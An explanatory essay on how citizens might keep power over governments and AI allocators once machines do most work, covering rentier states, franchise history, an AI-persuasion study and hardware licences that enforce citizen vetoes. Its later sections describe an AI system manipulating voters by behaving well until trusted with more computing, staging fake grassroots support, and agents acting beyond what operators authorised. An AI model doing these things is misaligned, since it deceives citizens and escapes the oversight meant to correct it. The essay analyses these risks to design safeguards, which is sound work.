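Giving people a real say can also make them more accepting of a decision, sometimes without changing it much. Benjamin Olken (2010) arranged for 49 Indonesian villages to choose public works either at a meeting of local leaders, as they usually did, or by a direct vote. The two methods led to much the same projects, but people in villages that voted were far more satisfied and more willing to contribute labour or materials. The vote was binding, so a village would have built something else if its residents had voted differently.

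An allocator could apply that standard to its own consultations. The Komitee in Winterthur gave its members receipts showing what their points had funded, but an agency could go further and rerun the allocation program with different answers from citizens. Suppose residents ask for more weight on town B, and the split stays at 12 and 0. If no answer would have moved a single unit, the consultation gave residents no power over the split. But if they chose a weight of 2.5 when 3.1 would have sent everything to B, they had that power and decided not to use it.

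## Would citizens keep the power to enforce their decisions?

A binding vote, like the one in Olken's Indonesian villages, works only if somebody carries out the result. If residents voted for more weight on town B and the government ignored them, they could sue, strike, withhold taxes or refuse to obey. Even a lawsuit would depend on officials and police willing to enforce the judgment. Some writers fear that in an automated economy, citizens could still vote but would have no way to enforce the result.

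### Why governments have needed their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep states and economies working in their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because states and companies can't run without them. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even dictators a reason to educate the population and avoid provoking it too far. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that its importance is hard to see because no society has ever been without it.

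If a government collects £100 billion a month and £80 billion of that depends on people's work, a month-long strike by half the workforce costs it about £40 billion. Once machines do most of the work and only £8 billion depends on people, the same strike costs it about £4 billion. Workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would lose so little that it could wait for the strike to end.

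Refusing to pay taxes likewise puts less pressure on a government if most of its revenue comes from a few automated companies. Disobedience matters less too, because a ruler with automated police doesn't have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made a similar point about coups, but Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that anyone plans to seize power. In their account, companies replace workers because machines are cheaper, and governments automate their offices because rival countries are doing it.

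In the milder version of the scenario, people stay prosperous and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain what existing laws mean, so electing different politicians has less and less effect. In the extreme version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that fear of revolution led wealthy minorities in nineteenth-century Europe to give the vote to people who would tax them. In their account, the rich, like Barro and Gordon's policymaker, couldn't make a believable promise. Workers could threaten revolt only at certain times, such as during an economic crisis. The rich could offer them money then, but everybody knew the payments might stop when the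 danger passed. The vote was more convincing because it let workers set taxes in quiet years as well.

For example, a revolution might be worth 40 to the workers over the next ten years, and the rich might be able to pay them at most 10 a year. A promise to pay 10 every year would be worth 100 if the workers believed it. But if they expect only this year's payment, the offer is worth 10 and they revolt. If they could use the vote to get 6 a year, the vote would be worth 60 and they would accept it.

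This explanation is worrying for an automated economy. If workers could never again threaten the rich, the rich would have less reason to let them keep the vote or to respect the results.

Fear of revolution is only one explanation for why elites extended the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued that much of Britain's elite gained from a wider vote, because politicians then had to offer public goods such as clean water instead of favours to a few supporters. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody expected them to revolt. If people in power also extended the vote because it improved government or because they thought it was right, those reasons could remain after the economy stops needing workers.

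Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, follows the more pessimistic explanation to its conclusion, which he calls a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. A feudal lord was much richer than his peasants but still needed them to grow his food, as well as a steward and a blacksmith. Owners of capable robots might need nobody, and they would then have no material reason to support public schools, hospitals or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

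Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family pays tax on its profits, its employees' wages and the things it buys. If it converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, it no longer needs to sell anything or pay anyone, so there are no transactions to tax. A government could respond by taxing the land, the factory or the electricity, much as England taxed windows for more than 150 years. But the government would have to collect the money from people who no longer needed much from it and could spend heavily on resisting.

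### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments listen less when they don't need people's taxes. Kuwait, for example, has no personal income tax, and most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state. The country had an elected parliament for most of the years after 1963, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

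The wider evidence is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil-dependent countries may have been undemocratic before they found oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over most of the oil revenue that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends more on who receives the revenue than on how much oil a country has.

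Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had given all adults the vote more than fifty years before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and governments are normally supposed to spend no more than the fund's expected return. Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

But Norway still needs its citizens, because most adults work and pay high taxes. Its experience suggests that a country with strong institutions can handle a large oil income, but it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed workers. Even Kuwait needs people to serve as police and soldiers. An automated state could therefore be freer to ignore its population than any oil state has been.

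### Earlier predictions of collapse

Democratic institutions have survived many predictions of their decline. In 1975 *The Crisis of Democracy*, by Michel Crozier, Samuel Huntington and Joji Watanuki, warned that Western democracies were becoming too difficult to govern. Those countries are still democracies half a century later. Some also no longer need their citizens to serve as conscripts. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result.

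Most pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, but politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. As long as politicians compete for office, voting alone gives people some power, because a politician who ignores a large group risks losing its votes to an opponent.

This is good evidence against assuming that people lose their political power as soon as the economy stops needing them. But pensioners live among workers who care about their parents and expect to retire themselves. The American army still needs volunteers, and taxpayers still fund it. No country has stopped needing its people's labour, taxes and military service at once, so these cases are only a limited guide to what would happen if one did.

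*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress were uneven, nurses or electricians might remain hard to replace for decades, and their strikes would still be disruptive. That would give citizens more time to respond, though office workers might have lost their bargaining power by then.

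### A system that can persuade its voters

Citizens could also lose control while their votes still counted, if the AI system they were voting on changed their minds. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem for their design, in which people contribute credits to authorise or halt an AI system. Earlier methods of funding public projects didn't have this problem, because the projects, such as bridges, couldn't influence residents' decisions.

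The formula that protects citizens from one wealthy opponent also makes persuasion more rewarding. If three supporters give 4 credits each and one objector gives 36, both sides count as 36 and the system can't start. If the system then persuades two more people to give 4 credits each, its support rises to 100. Those 8 credits add 64 points because the formula rewards having many supporters. A system that can hold thousands of conversations at once is well placed to find more supporters.

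An AI system could manipulate citizens without lying. People judge a system partly by its record, so it could behave unusually well until they trusted it with more computing time. It could also create the appearance of a grassroots campaign. Chandra and colleagues define a limit, δ, on how far the system can shift people's valuations. They ask for a method that provably gives the same decision as it would have given without manipulation within that limit, but they haven't found one.

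The proposed partial safeguards include settling claims of harm by evidence instead of popularity, and separating the people who operate the system from those who govern it. But settling claims by evidence requires a trusted judge of what counts as harm. A power cut is easy to establish, but if an allocator slightly underfunds mental health care, the damage may take years to appear and experts may dispute its cause. Voters will then have to rely more on their impressions of the system.

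### How persuasive is AI?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, first released the preprint in June 2026.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, people who talked to an AI persuader moved their ratings about 13 points towards the position the AI argued for.

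| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

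Speed seems to explain much of the difference. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People largely couldn't tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

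In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

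The study doesn't show that an allocator could win a vote on its own rules. The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the results don't show whether a system would try this by itself. A 13-point change in agreement also doesn't mean that 13 per cent of voters would switch sides. Participants had agreed to a long conversation and heard from only one persuader, whereas voters in a real campaign could ignore the system or listen to its opponents. Nobody's income or medical care depended on the answer, and a disabled person voting on her own hours of help might be much harder to persuade. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

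But an effect that fades over months could still decide a vote held the next day. One safeguard would be to require two votes six months apart before an allocator gained new powers. This would help less if the allocator kept talking to voters between the votes, and the study didn't test repeated conversations. Electoral law could also ban the allocator from campaigning, or limit its messages to the length and speed of a human's.

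### Enforcing a veto

A vote to stop an AI system has no effect if the system keeps running, even if the vote was free from manipulation. In 2026, AI agents acted beyond what their operators had authorised. A law can punish the people responsible for a system, but it can't by itself stop software that doesn't follow instructions, and the punishment may come after the damage.

The signed licences that Chandra and colleagues propose would let hardware enforce citizens' decisions. The chips would stop when their licence ran out, even without a network connection, so citizens could shut the system down by refusing to renew the licence, whether or not the system or its operator cooperated. The technology exists only as prototypes. It can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the model did harm.

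Several bodies could share the signing key, so that no minister or company could renew a licence alone. For instance, a licence might need signatures from any three of five bodies, including a court, a regulator and a citizens' jury. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be less than 1 per cent. But if the president appointed the heads of all five, the risk could be close to that of a single keyholder.

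Hardware couldn't replace the law, because three keyholders could still ignore a vote and sign. Courts would need the power to remove keyholders who did so, and inspectors would have to look for chips that worked without a licence. Citizens would also need a workable fallback, because otherwise refusing to renew a hospital system's licence would hurt patients long before it hurt the government.

### Keeping some leverage

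Public ownership of the machines could replace some of the bargaining power that people now get from work. The public could receive income from the machines and vote on how to use them. It would also control some of the data and computing power, which Kasy argues let their owners choose what an algorithm optimises. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state distributes the wealth from AI, citizens depend on the state for their income, which gives it leverage over them.

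Alaska shows how insecure such an income can be. In 2016 its governor vetoed about half the money for the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, which cut each resident's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska was short of money, so the cut may have been reasonable, but the ruling meant that the formula in the law didn't guarantee residents a payment.

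Giving each person their own share would make it harder for a government to cut everyone's income at once. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a small group ended up with much of the economy. A ban on selling would prevent that, but millions of tiny shareholders might still have little control over managers. Carvalho also shows how one investor could use a chain of majority stakes to control companies worth $300 billion with only 30 per cent of the rights to their profits. He wants competition regulators to trace such control instead of looking only at each company's market share.

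Carvalho also wants democratic countries other than the United States to develop their own AI systems, so that American companies couldn't cut off their access. Similarly, Goldstein and Salib's confidence that a democracy could seize a dominant domestic AI company is more justified if the government has other suppliers, although using several would cost more than using one.

Citizens would need independent advice as well as independent machines. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides of a debate have equally good AI, the company that supplies it can decide which positions it will argue for. Before a vote on an allocator, a jury could hear from advisers chosen by supporters and opponents. Each side would get the same number of words, and the jury would have time to check their claims. Carvalho wants to choose some members of the legislature by lot, partly to protect ordinary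 people's interests from a small elite connected to AI companies. These members would also need good advisers, because they might know less than professional politicians and couldn't be voted out.

All these protections would be easier to win while governments and companies still need people. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, describe how delay could make this harder. If AI makes a few people much richer, they can gain more political influence and block policies that would reduce inequality, which then grows further. Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, public funding for election campaigns and more participatory budgeting. Carvalho adds that people may find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know who will gain from AI.

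Acemoglu and Robinson's argument suggests that workers who have bargaining power now should use it to demand continuing control as well as a future income. If a law promised every adult £15,000 a year from 2040, a later government could simply repeal it. If the law also required elected citizens to sign the allocator's licence every year, that government would also have to bypass the chips that enforce the licence.
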